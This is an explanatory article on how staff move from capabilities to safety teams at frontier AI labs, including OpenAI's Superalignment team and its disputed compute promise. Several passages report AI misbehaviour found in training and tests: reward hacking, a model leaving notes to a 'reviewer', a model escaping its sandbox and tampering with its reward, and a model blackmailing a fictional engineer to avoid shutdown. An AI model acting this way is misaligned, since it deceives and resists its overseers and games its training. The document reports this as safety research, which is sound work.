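# Internal transfers from capabilities teams to safety teams at frontier AI labs

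## What counts as an internal transfer from capabilities to safety

An internal transfer from capabilities to safety happens when someone at a frontier artificial intelligence (AI) lab switches from working mainly on making models more capable to working mainly on the harm that models may do, without changing employer. Frontier labs train models at or near the most capable level of their time, and the usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A capabilities team mainly works to make models more capable, cheaper or more useful as products. A safety team mainly works to find, measure or reduce harm from models.

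A person who trained language models last year and studies their failures this year has clearly transferred. But labs also lend engineers to safety projects temporarily, rename teams, and put whole departments under new executives, and these events can look alike from outside. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of who does what in a lab.

### How a lab divides its technical staff

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. The people who work on it choose and clean the data, test design changes on small models, and watch the large training run for faults. Leike, then co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, told Filan in the 2023 podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that a large run takes a few months. Pretraining staff therefore probably spend an ordinary week on small experiments for the next run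 or on monitoring the current one.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for the outcomes of its actions. RL staff build environments, each consisting of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a rule that scores the result. They also look for reward hacking, where a model collects the reward without doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's own account of its work before and after a series of security incidents, gives an example. In February 2026, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was leaving notes to a "reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one. They discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

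Product engineers build the applications and features that customers use to reach the model. They count as capabilities staff because their main task is to make the model useful, though many of them never work on training. Infrastructure engineers are harder to classify. Anthropic describes its Engineering team as building the systems that make its Claude models "reliable and trustworthy", which could describe either capabilities or safety work.

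Alignment is work on making a model's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend. Much of this work resembles other machine-learning research. Leike divided it into ordinary engineering (writing an experiment, running it, reading the results) and decisions specific to alignment, such as which experiment would help people supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check. Alignment staff at Anthropic also test models in invented situations to look for bad conduct. Steen, Le and colleagues write that the company first ran a live assessment of this kind during training with the Claude 4 family. The faults that surfaced included agentic misalignment, such as a model blackmailing a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown.

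Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, which Anthropic calls a foundation for AI safety. Leike described an OpenAI project in which researchers had GPT-4 explain individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 from their activity patterns, then scored the explanations automatically. He said most of the explanations were poor, but the scoring let the team search a very large number of them for patterns.

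Safeguards are measures that prevent or detect dangerous use or behaviour of a deployed model. When Anthropic introduced a Safeguards Research Team in 2025, it listed the team's topics as jailbreak robustness (resistance to prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), automated red teaming (automated attacks on the company's own systems to find weak points) and monitoring. The team is part of a larger Safeguards organisation, which builds the deployment infrastructure, implements the safety mechanisms and maintains the rules for users.

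Whether security work counts as safety work is debatable, but it seems reasonable to include the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the containment of models, and to leave out the rest. A stolen or sabotaged model could do harm, and Anthropic lists security beside safeguards and alignment in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of goals. Anthropic says that in the spring of 2026, a company-wide effort under its security team reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and set computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. But security teams also guard trade secrets and customer data, as they would at any software company.

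Many of the Roadmap's goals require people from different departments to coordinate, so an organisation chart is an imperfect guide to who does safety work in a given month.

### Four questions

Four criteria distinguish a transfer from similar events: whether the employer stays the same, whether the person's main task has changed, whether their reporting line has changed, and whether the change is meant to last.

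Much of the movement that makes the news doesn't count as an internal transfer because the person changed employers. For example, Dylan Scandinaro, who ran OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, was hired from Anthropic in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

A person's main task is the purpose they are accountable for. Daily activity is a poor guide to it, because writing and running experiments looks much the same on an RL team and an alignment team, as Leike's description implies. The teams differ in what counts as success, which may be a higher score on a hard set of problems for the RL team and finding a dangerous model behavior before release for the alignment team.

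When a person's task changes within one company, their reporting line and the intended duration of the change help distinguish the types of move.

| Type of move | Same employer? | Main task changed? | Reporting line changed? | Meant to last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary transfer | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Recruitment into a new team | Yes for colleagues, no for outside hires | Yes for people from capabilities teams | Yes, to a team that did not exist before | Yes, while the team lasts |
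| Temporary reassignment | Yes | Yes, for a time | Sometimes | No |
| Reorganisation | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Usually |

The four questions do not always distinguish voluntary transfer from recruitment into a new team, because the answers are nearly the same. In a voluntary transfer, a person asks to join an existing team, while in recruitment, the founders of a new team look for staff and find some of them among their colleagues. A move can be a bit of both. Consent is not among the four questions because outsiders can rarely establish it. A manager's suggestion, for example, may be an offer or an instruction. If a company orders a move and intends it to be permanent, the person has still transferred, though not voluntarily.

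"Meant to last" refers to the intention at the time of the move. OpenAI announced Superalignment in 2023 with a four-year goal and dissolved it in May 2024, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) recounts. A researcher who joined it from another OpenAI team still counts as having transferred.

### Hard cases

An RL researcher can spend a month repairing faulty training environments without leaving the RL team. Anthropic asked for this work in April 2026, when it froze changes to its production environments for roughly a month and told environment owners to test and fix what they had built. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and let them back only after repair.

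Such repairs may greatly improve safety. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it, and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The model had misbehaved less before that training. This is a company's experiment on its own model, but it is fair evidence that repairing environments prevents harm.

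Even so, the researcher in the example has not transferred. They have the same manager and the same responsibility for the environments, and they will resume building new ones when the freeze ends. The repairs also serve capabilities, since a model learns little of use from a broken task. The researcher would count as having transferred if they permanently joined the group that monitors and vets environments, whose job includes rejecting colleagues' work. Counting transfers this way misses safety work done inside capabilities teams, some of which may matter more than a transfer.

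Lending a product engineer to security for a few months is a temporary reassignment, not a transfer. In 2026, Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work. The engineers' main task changed, but the change was not meant to last. If an engineer later chose to stay in security, a transfer would date from that choice. The figure of 150 also can't be read as the number who moved to safety work, because reliability (keeping a service running) and privacy mostly do not concern harm from models, and Anthropic did not say how many engineers went to each area.

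Transfers are harder to classify when a method for making models follow human intent becomes a product feature. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Leike had worked on RLHF as an alignment researcher at DeepMind. He told Filan that after ChatGPT's success, the work of improving it passed to many other teams at OpenAI. Someone who refined RLHF throughout would have kept the same employer and daily activity, but the purpose of their work would have drifted from learning how to make a model follow intent towards making a product that people like. Judged by purpose, they would have moved out of safety, possibly without changing teams.

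RLHF serves both capabilities and safety, since a model that follows instructions is arguably also a safer model. The classification therefore has to depend on which goal the team puts first when the two conflict, for example whether it would ship a change that users prefer but that makes the model's errors harder to spot. Outsiders often cannot tell, and such cases are best recorded as mixed.

Finally, a lab may place a safety team under a research executive. In July 2026, OpenAI's safety teams began to report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Nothing in the announcement implied that the teams' members had taken up different work, so this was a reorganisation rather than a transfer from capabilities to safety. Counting everyone under Glaese as safety staff would show an increase that did not happen. The new reporting line may well affect what the safety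 teams can do, but that is a question of their independence.

### What outsiders can observe

Applying the four questions requires facts that labs mostly don't publish. Announcements are the most reliable source, but they leave gaps. Anthropic's notice about its Safeguards Research Team named the leader, Mrinank Sharma, and nine members, but not their previous jobs, so readers can't tell whether a member came from another team, such as RL, or was a new hire. For larger moves, companies tend to give numbers without names. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference (the running of trained models), and was moving more than 100 others.

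Author lists show who contributed to a paper, but a pretraining specialist who starts to appear on alignment papers may have transferred, or only helped with someone else's experiment for a month. Personal pages give dates and titles. For example, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* cites Johannes Heidecke's LinkedIn profile for the year he joined OpenAI. But people write these pages themselves, and a title such as "member of technical staff" can cover almost any team.

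Interviews contain information that no company page records, but it comes from memory and from one side. Leike said that his own team had about 20 people. Although he worked at OpenAI, he could give only a rough estimate for the product-facing alignment work elsewhere in the company, "probably more than a hundred people or even hundreds".

Sometimes even a team's existence is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July 2026, but OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not. According to both accounts, senior people within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI named the executive they report to only when it issued the denial, so an outsider could not have known the reporting line before then.

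Headcounts by team are also unavailable. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* cites the company's stock-market filing for a total of 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024. Around the same time, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* repeated a press estimate of "more than 2,500", less than half the filed number. A move of 100 people is about 2% of the filed total. It could be a far larger share of the RL or pretraining team, but outsiders can't calculate that share without knowing the size of those teams.

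Refused requests leave no public trace unless the person complains or resigns, so a lab that grants every request to move could have the same few publicly known transfers as a lab that refuses most of them. Unannounced moves are also missing from the public record. They are probably the majority, because companies have little reason to publish anything when a junior engineer changes teams. The known cases lean towards senior people, published authors and people who give interviews. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of transfers but not a rate.

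## How individual researchers change teams inside a lab

A researcher who wants to move from capabilities work to safety work at the same lab has to hear of an opening, try out the work, persuade the receiving team, get their manager's release, hand over their old duties and learn a new field. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described parts of this process. They say less about getting a manager's release than about the steps before and after it. The best guide to that step is how large technology companies usually handle transfers.

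| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Learning of an opening | Partly documented at OpenAI and Anthropic; internal vacancy lists are an inference |
| Trial or side project | Documented at OpenAI for product work; an inference for safety work |
| Agreement of the receiving team | Anthropic publishes its criteria for outside applicants; their use for colleagues is an inference |
| Release by the present manager | One documented case at OpenAI, between two product teams; otherwise an inference |
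| Handover | An inference |
| First months in the new field | Partly documented at Anthropic, for interpretability |

### Finding an opening and trying out the work

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later, describes a loosely organised company in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). He writes that nearly all communication ran through the messaging service Slack. When he first asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though the company had one by the time he wrote. A researcher there would probably have heard of an opening from a colleague or a Slack channel. But French-Owen also calls OpenAI very secretive, with several Slack workspaces that had different permissions, so an RL engineer may not have been able to see what a safety team was planning.

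Researchers can also learn what a safety team needs from its published research. Anthropic's interpretability team posts short public notes on unfinished work and, in *Circuits Updates* (2025), asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Emmanuel Ameisen, who moved from fine-tuning to interpretability at Anthropic, said in the 2025 Latent Space podcast interview *The Utility of Interpretability* that he had followed the field's papers with interest before he decided to work on it. Large technology companies usually also list vacancies on an internal site, and labs with thousands of employees probably do the same.

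A side project lets a researcher and a prospective team find out whether a move would work. At OpenAI, according to French-Owen, a handful of people would often start something without asking permission, and a team would form around it if it showed promise. Three or four prototypes of Codex, the company's coding agent, existed before OpenAI decided to launch one. His examples come from product work, but a researcher could presumably start a safety experiment the same way. But French-Owen also says that most research began when a problem caught a researcher's interest, and that problems people considered boring or solved probably had no one working on them. Side projects would then draw volunteers to the more intriguing safety questions and few to routine work such as maintaining monitoring systems.

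Joint projects are a more formal way to try safety work. In a job advertisement for interpretability researchers, Anthropic mentions an "Interpretability Architectures" project on which the team collaborates with Pretraining. A pretraining engineer on such a project could work with interpretability staff for months while keeping the same manager. It is unknown whether anyone has transferred this way.

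Interpretability also suits a trial because it can take little compute. Ameisen pointed out that many of the field's papers study open-source models, some small enough to run on a laptop. Testing a new way of supervising a frontier model during RL would take far more compute, and probably a team's backing from the start.

### Getting accepted and getting released

In its job advertisements, Anthropic asks researchers for a strong research record in any field and some previous work on interpretability. It doesn't ask research engineers for interpretability work, and it encourages people new to the subject to apply, because the infrastructure skills are similar to those behind a production language model. For example, the company writes that training a dictionary-learning model, which separates a language model's internal activity into individual concepts, looks a lot like pretraining.

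By these criteria, a pretraining engineer could qualify for the engineering job immediately, while a colleague who wanted to design interpretability experiments would need a side project first. The company wrote the advertisements for outsiders, but it probably judges its own staff by similar standards, though less formally, because the receiving team can ask people who have worked with the applicant.

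Anthropic also doesn't sharply separate research from engineering, which should make it easier to change teams. The company states on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that its engineers do lots of research and its researchers do lots of engineering, and that about half of its technical staff had no machine-learning experience before they joined.

One of the Latent Space hosts told Ameisen that people at Anthropic seemed to move around a lot, and that he knew of no other industry where an engineer could cross into research like that. Ameisen replied that getting an experiment to run and interpreting the result correctly is often harder than having the idea. He thought the most productive people find the shortest way to test an idea, which is mostly engineering. He said he had seen colleagues at Anthropic do this well on one team and then just as well in a completely different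 domain.

Ameisen's explanation fits the engineering advertisement, which lists skills that a pretraining engineer already has. This is a good reason to think that moves into interpretability are feasible, but it is weaker evidence of how often Anthropic approves them. Ameisen was also describing his own employer, and a careers page is meant to attract applicants.

The receiving team's agreement may also cover what the newcomer is allowed to study. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that after the company dissolved its Superalignment team, some of the remaining staff moved to other teams that let them work on similar projects. These staff were already safety researchers, but someone transferring from capabilities would need the same permission to do the safety work they moved for.

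Next, the current manager releases the researcher. French-Owen witnessed the best-documented case during the launch of Codex in 2025. His team needed a few experienced ChatGPT engineers to meet its launch date and asked their managers for them. Two engineers were ready to help the next day, without waiting for quarterly planning or a reallocation of headcount. French-Owen concluded that teams at OpenAI were "much more fluid" than they might be elsewhere.

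This case shows that OpenAI's managers could release people overnight. It is weaker evidence about transfers to safety teams, because both teams built products and the request came from the receiving team, which had a launch to meet. A researcher who asks to join an alignment team usually has no deadline to point to. French-Owen doesn't say whether the engineers stayed on Codex, so they may only have been on loan. OpenAI also grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during his year there, and such fast growth tends to bring more formal procedures.

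At large technology companies, an employee can usually apply for an opening on another team after a minimum period in their current job. If that team's manager makes an offer, they agree on a transfer date with the employee's current manager, who can often delay the move but cannot normally block it permanently. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI and Anthropic follow such rules.

Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta probably follow the ordinary procedure more closely, because they work for older and much larger companies with established personnel departments. French-Owen's account is consistent with this for Google. He thought it remarkable that OpenAI could still change direction so quickly at its size, and wrote that Google clearly couldn't. He likened OpenAI to Meta in its early years, which is little evidence about Meta now. These are one engineer's impressions of how fast companies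 move, and he was not writing about transfers.

### Handover and the first months

How a researcher hands over work depends on the job. Someone in pretraining would cause the least disruption by leaving between large training runs, which can mean waiting some months. An RL engineer who owns training environments has to find a new owner for them. Without one, an environment could easily go unrepaired in a freeze like Anthropic's in April 2026. A careful handover is therefore also a safety measure, though the engineer may see it as the last chore before the real safety work begins.

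The researcher then learns the new field. Ameisen thought interpretability takes less preparation than older sciences because it is young and has fewer ideas to learn. The first is superposition, the hypothesis that a language model represents more concepts than it has neurons. It can do so by storing each concept as a direction in the space of neuron activity. With two neurons, for example, a model could represent five concepts as five directions, spread out like the spokes of a wheel. Each neuron then helps represent several concepts, which would explain why most single neurons in a language model make no sense to people.

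To recover the concepts, researchers train a second, smaller model called a sparse autoencoder. It expands the neurons' activity into a larger set of units, one for each suspected concept, then compresses them to reproduce the original activity. Training rewards it for using only a few units at a time, so each unit tends to represent one recognisable thing. Anthropic compares this kind of dictionary learning to pretraining, and a newcomer from pretraining or fine-tuning would find most of the practical work familiar.

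The newcomer also has to learn how to test an explanation. In one experiment that Ameisen described, researchers prompted a model with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They found a representation of Texas inside the model, which suggested that it had worked out the state before the capital. But the model might have memorised the answer and represented Texas without using it. To check, the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento", which showed that the intermediate step did affect the answer. A fine-tuning engineer could run an experiment like this early on, but would probably take longer to learn to recognise that the first finding needed the second test.

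Moving to a safety team can also mean waiting longer for results. Ameisen called interpretability long-term, high-risk and high-reward research compared with fine-tuning. Someone used to seeing their work in the next product release may find the wait hard.

Other safety fields may be harder to enter. Experience with large training runs doesn't directly teach the judgement that Leike considered specific to alignment, such as knowing which experiments are worth running. Safeguards staff need to know how people misuse models, which a pretraining engineer may never have had to think about.

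### Individual careers

Ameisen's move is the clearest case of a voluntary transfer. Before joining Anthropic, he was head of AI at Insight Data Science and wrote a practical book on building machine-learning products. At Anthropic he fine-tuned the company's production models, then moved to interpretability. He gave no date for the move, but he co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an interpretability paper Anthropic published in 2024, so he was contributing to the field by then. He was also lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025. He has worked on interpretability long enough to rule out a temporary loan.

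He gave two reasons for the move. His fascination with the field had grown until he wanted to work in it, and he became more excited about understanding Anthropic's models as they improved. Neither reason was a worry about harm, though later in the interview he said that knowing nothing about models becomes scarier as people use them in more and more of their work. A lab that wants more transfers into interpretability might therefore appeal to curiosity as much as to concern about safety, but one person's account is weak evidence for a recruitment policy.

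Lilian Weng changed fields twice inside OpenAI. According to AINews' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*, she worked on robotics from 2018, moved to applied research in 2021, and moved to safety systems in 2023. She led the safety systems team and was vice-president of research and safety when she announced that her last day would be 15 November 2024.

The move from applied research to safety systems meets the definition of a transfer, but these dates don't show whether she asked for the job or the company asked her to take it. A company that wants a leader for a safety team may approach a proven manager and arrange the move in a conversation, without the steps a junior engineer would go through. Her successor, Johannes Heidecke, had joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, The Next Web reported, so a background in capabilities was evidently not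 required to run the team.

Weng left safety work at OpenAI and became a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. In July 2026 she announced that she was leaving the startup because the role was taking a toll on her health and she wanted a more focused position (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026). Within days she had rejoined OpenAI, according to Constantin's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026). She now works on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

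John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is a less certain case. He led the post-training of the model behind ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic*. By the time he left in August 2024, he was head of the alignment science team, according to Neowin's *One of OpenAI's co-founders departs; company president is taking an extended leave*. Together these reports make a transfer inside OpenAI probable. In his farewell note, quoted in Fortune (2025), Schulman wrote that he wanted to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. "Deepen" suggests that he was already working on alignment, but the note doesn't date the change or make clear whether he had given up post-training. He directly confirmed only the later move to Anthropic.

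Schulman wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving OpenAI. If so, a senior person can hold a leading alignment job at one lab and still go elsewhere to do the research personally. For people at his level, the difficulty may be that an internal transfer leads to a management post when they would rather run experiments. He stayed at Anthropic only briefly, and in February 2025 Fortune reported his move to Murati's startup. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also turned to alignment while at the company, as co-leader of Superalignment.

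Tom Henighan writes on his personal page that he studied scaling laws at OpenAI and now works on interpretability at Anthropic. Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and compute grow, and they help labs plan larger models. His move to interpretability was therefore a real change of subject, but it coincided with a change of company. He was one of Anthropic's first employees and also helped build its core infrastructure for training and evaluating models. His publications there include interpretability papers from 2021 onwards, so he seems to have combined the two kinds of work from early on. This makes it hard to identify when, if ever, he transferred between them inside Anthropic.

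Bowen Baker may have moved from a capabilities team to safety work at OpenAI. In his 2025 conference talk, *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability*, he discussed how OpenAI reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to catch misbehaviour during training and deployment. This is safety work, but the talk cannot establish when he started it or which team he left.

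The people in these cases were all successful enough for outsiders to notice. Ameisen led a prominent paper, Weng ran a department, and Schulman had helped found the company, so he presumably did not need permission the way a new engineer would. Their careers do not show how long approval takes for junior staff, or how many people try a safety project and return to their old team. They may also make the process look easier than it is. Ameisen thought moving into research had perhaps never been easier, but his own move had worked. A lab could answer much of this by publishing figures from its personnel records on how many capabilities staff apply to safety teams each year and how many move.

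## A safety team built partly from colleagues: OpenAI's Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The company recruited for the team among its own staff and made one of its most senior researchers a co-leader. Less than a year after the announcement, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

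### The founding

OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that Leike would lead the team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. Researchers and engineers from the earlier alignment team were joining them, along with researchers from elsewhere in the company.

Leike had led alignment at OpenAI since 2021, as Wiblin noted when interviewing him for the 80,000 Hours podcast shortly after the announcement, so he was not changing fields.

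Sutskever's move counts as a transfer because he changed his main task. OpenAI wrote that he had made the alignment of superintelligence his "core research focus", and the four-year goal implies that he meant to stay. But he kept the title of chief scientist, so he didn't have to give up his old position, as an RL engineer moving to safety would. The change was also less sudden than it looked, because earlier in 2023 he and Leike had co-authored the study that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2.

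Part of Superalignment was OpenAI's existing alignment team under a new name. Leike told Filan that the alignment team had two halves in 2022. "Practical alignment" worked on OpenAI's current models, and other teams had since taken over its work. "Scalable alignment" worked on problems that future models might pose, which Leike said was now basically what Superalignment did. For people from that half, the launch was a reorganisation. The only transfers were members who came from other kinds of work at OpenAI, and the company didn't say how many of the roughly 20 initial members had done so. Leike expected perhaps 30 members by the end of the year and thought the team would probably stay below 100 throughout its four years.

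OpenAI openly sought recruits with no background in safety. It called the alignment of superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and told successful machine-learning researchers that this was the time to switch. The team's plan helps explain why. Leike wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it on a very large scale, which he described to Filan as turning compute into alignment. People who had already trained large models would have been useful for this plan, whichever team they came from.

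### Who was on the team

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of Superalignment's members with their previous jobs. The nearest substitute is the author list of a December 2023 paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes the work as a joint project of the "Superalignment Generalization team", a group within Superalignment that studied how models behave on tasks too hard for people to supervise. It has ten primary authors, plus Leike and Sutskever. If Superalignment had grown to 30 people by then, as Leike had forecast, the list covers less than half of them.

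| Classification | Authors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal mover, confirmed | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI announced his change of research focus |
| Earlier alignment staff, confirmed | Jan Leike | Head of alignment before the team existed |
| Earlier alignment staff, probable | Leo Gao, Jeff Wu | Co-wrote the neuron study with Leike before the launch |
| Outside hire, probable | Collin Burns | Earlier paper written with academics |
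| Unclassified | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Bowen Baker, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Pavel Izmailov, Manas Joglekar, Jan Hendrik Kirchner | No career history in the paper |

Gao and Wu are only probable cases, because the only evidence for them is co-authorship. Burns had published a 2023 paper on finding knowledge inside language models, and his co-authors included the academics Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt. Leike told Filan that Burns was leading the generalisation work, which had started only recently. This is consistent with Burns having recently arrived from a university, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI credited Aschenbrenner as a contributor to the July 2023 announcement, so he was already a member of the team by then, but the announcement doesn't give his earlier job.

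Baker's name on the paper dates his safety work to 2023 at the latest, but it doesn't identify the team he came from.

The chief scientist, whose position was unlike anyone else's, is therefore the only person on the list confirmed to have moved internally. OpenAI said that others came from across the company, and some of them are probably among the seven unclassified authors. But readers can't use this paper to compare researchers from capabilities teams with the alignment staff they joined.

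### What the team's best-known paper tested

Burns and colleagues asked whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model without limiting it to the supervisor's level. People will face this problem if they have to supervise models smarter than themselves, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to set a ceiling. They then measured how much of the gap between the small model and this ceiling the weakly supervised model closed. If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the weakly supervised model scores 70%, it has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2.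 It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels. But on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task central to RLHF, the large models usually recovered only about 10%. The researchers concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. No method helped in every setting, and they warned that the test may be easier than the real problem, partly because the models' pretraining data already contained human-level work.

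Much of the method came from ordinary machine learning. The reward for confidence is close to an established technique for training on partly labelled data. The basic set-up resembles knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Izmailov had co-written a 2021 study of distillation, which *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) cites. The 2021 study found that models have surprising difficulty reproducing another model's predictions, even when they are large enough to do so. Similarly, Burns and colleagues found that their larger models copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than their smaller ones did. Chen had co-written a 2020 paper on self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself.

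This experience came from published research, so it is little evidence of what people from OpenAI's pretraining or RL teams contributed. But access to the company's models and data clearly mattered. The researchers used unreleased GPT-4-family models whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, and a private dataset from the training of ChatGPT. They also thanked non-author colleagues, including Schulman and Alec Radford, for technical advice, and OpenAI's Platform team for infrastructure help. A safety team inside a lab can evidently get some help from capabilities staff without anyone transferring.

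Other researchers also studied the question. For example, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical reasons why the strong model shouldn't train for too long on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had also seen this problem with long training in their experiments.

### The promise of 20% of compute

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the alignment of superintelligence. Leike told Wiblin that the secured compute included everything OpenAI had on order as well as what it was already using. He thought the commitment was far larger than any previous investment in alignment. He told Filan that the number had to be large enough to look serious, but that a much larger one might make people doubt whether OpenAI could still train frontier models.

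OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not 20% of whatever it would own later. If the company's compute grew tenfold, the promised amount would equal only 2% of the new total. The promise also had no schedule. According to one source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

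It was also unclear who would receive the compute. OpenAI called Superalignment its chief research bet but wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another team might use much of it to scale up Superalignment's methods. But Wiblin introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI was giving the compute to the Superalignment project, so even a well-informed outsider understood it as a promise to the team.

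About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between. The sources said that senior staff routinely refused the team's flex requests, that Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Neither executive responded to Kahn, and OpenAI didn't comment.

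A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026 and quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, cites four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. They put its actual share of the company's compute at 1% to 2%. A researcher on the team said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

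These figures are not directly comparable with the promise, because the 1% to 2% seems to be a share of all OpenAI's compute at the time, while the promise was a share of what the company had secured by July 2023. If the total had doubled since then, the team would have had 2% to 4% of the original amount. That is still far below 20%, though not far below the 5% a year the team would have received if OpenAI had spread the promised compute evenly over four years. The two reports may also share sources, since the team was small. Readers can't check this, because Kahn's sources spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or equity. Still, the reports agree on the main point, and OpenAI has not published figures that contradict them.

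In a letter in the summer of 2024, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, US senators asked OpenAI how it would keep the promise or, if it would not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Chief executive Sam Altman then posted that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV.

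This defence is partly fair. The original announcement did mention other teams, and Leike had said much the same to Wiblin. But "safety efforts" covers more than aligning superintelligence. For example, filtering harmful answers from ChatGPT could count towards the promise under Altman's wording but not under the original. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could technically still keep the promise despite dissolving the team that most people thought it was for.

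### The departures and the dissolution

Sutskever announced on Tuesday 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. Leike posted "I resigned" almost immediately afterwards (Fortune, 2024). An anonymous source in the NE Herald called Sutskever's exit the tipping point for Leike after a series of disagreements with the company. That Friday, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

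OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm so that they would not be isolated. This could help alignment researchers if it brought them closer to the people training the next model, but it also left them without a leader whose main job was to argue for their work.

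After the dissolution, some of the team's 25 people continued similar projects on other teams, by Kokotajlo's account, and Baker was still doing safety research at OpenAI in 2025. Others left the company. By the end of August 2024, Goldman's list of departed safety researchers included Burns, Kirchner and Wu. OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak before the leaders resigned. Counting Leike and Sutskever, six of the paper's twelve authors had left within nine months of its publication.

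Sutskever founded an AI company, and Leike went to Anthropic to continue his alignment research. Goldman didn't report where Burns, Kirchner and Wu went. There is also no public list of the teams that took in the people who stayed, so it is impossible to say how many of those who had transferred from capabilities work went back to it.

### What Sutskever's status achieved

Sutskever probably helped get the team started. A chief scientist who makes alignment his main work shows other researchers that it is a respectable career move, and OpenAI featured him prominently in a recruiting announcement. He also influenced the research. Leike told Filan that he had originally planned not to rely on models generalising beyond the kinds of task people could check. Sutskever kept asking whether researchers could understand such generalisation, and that question became the subject of the team's best-known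 paper.

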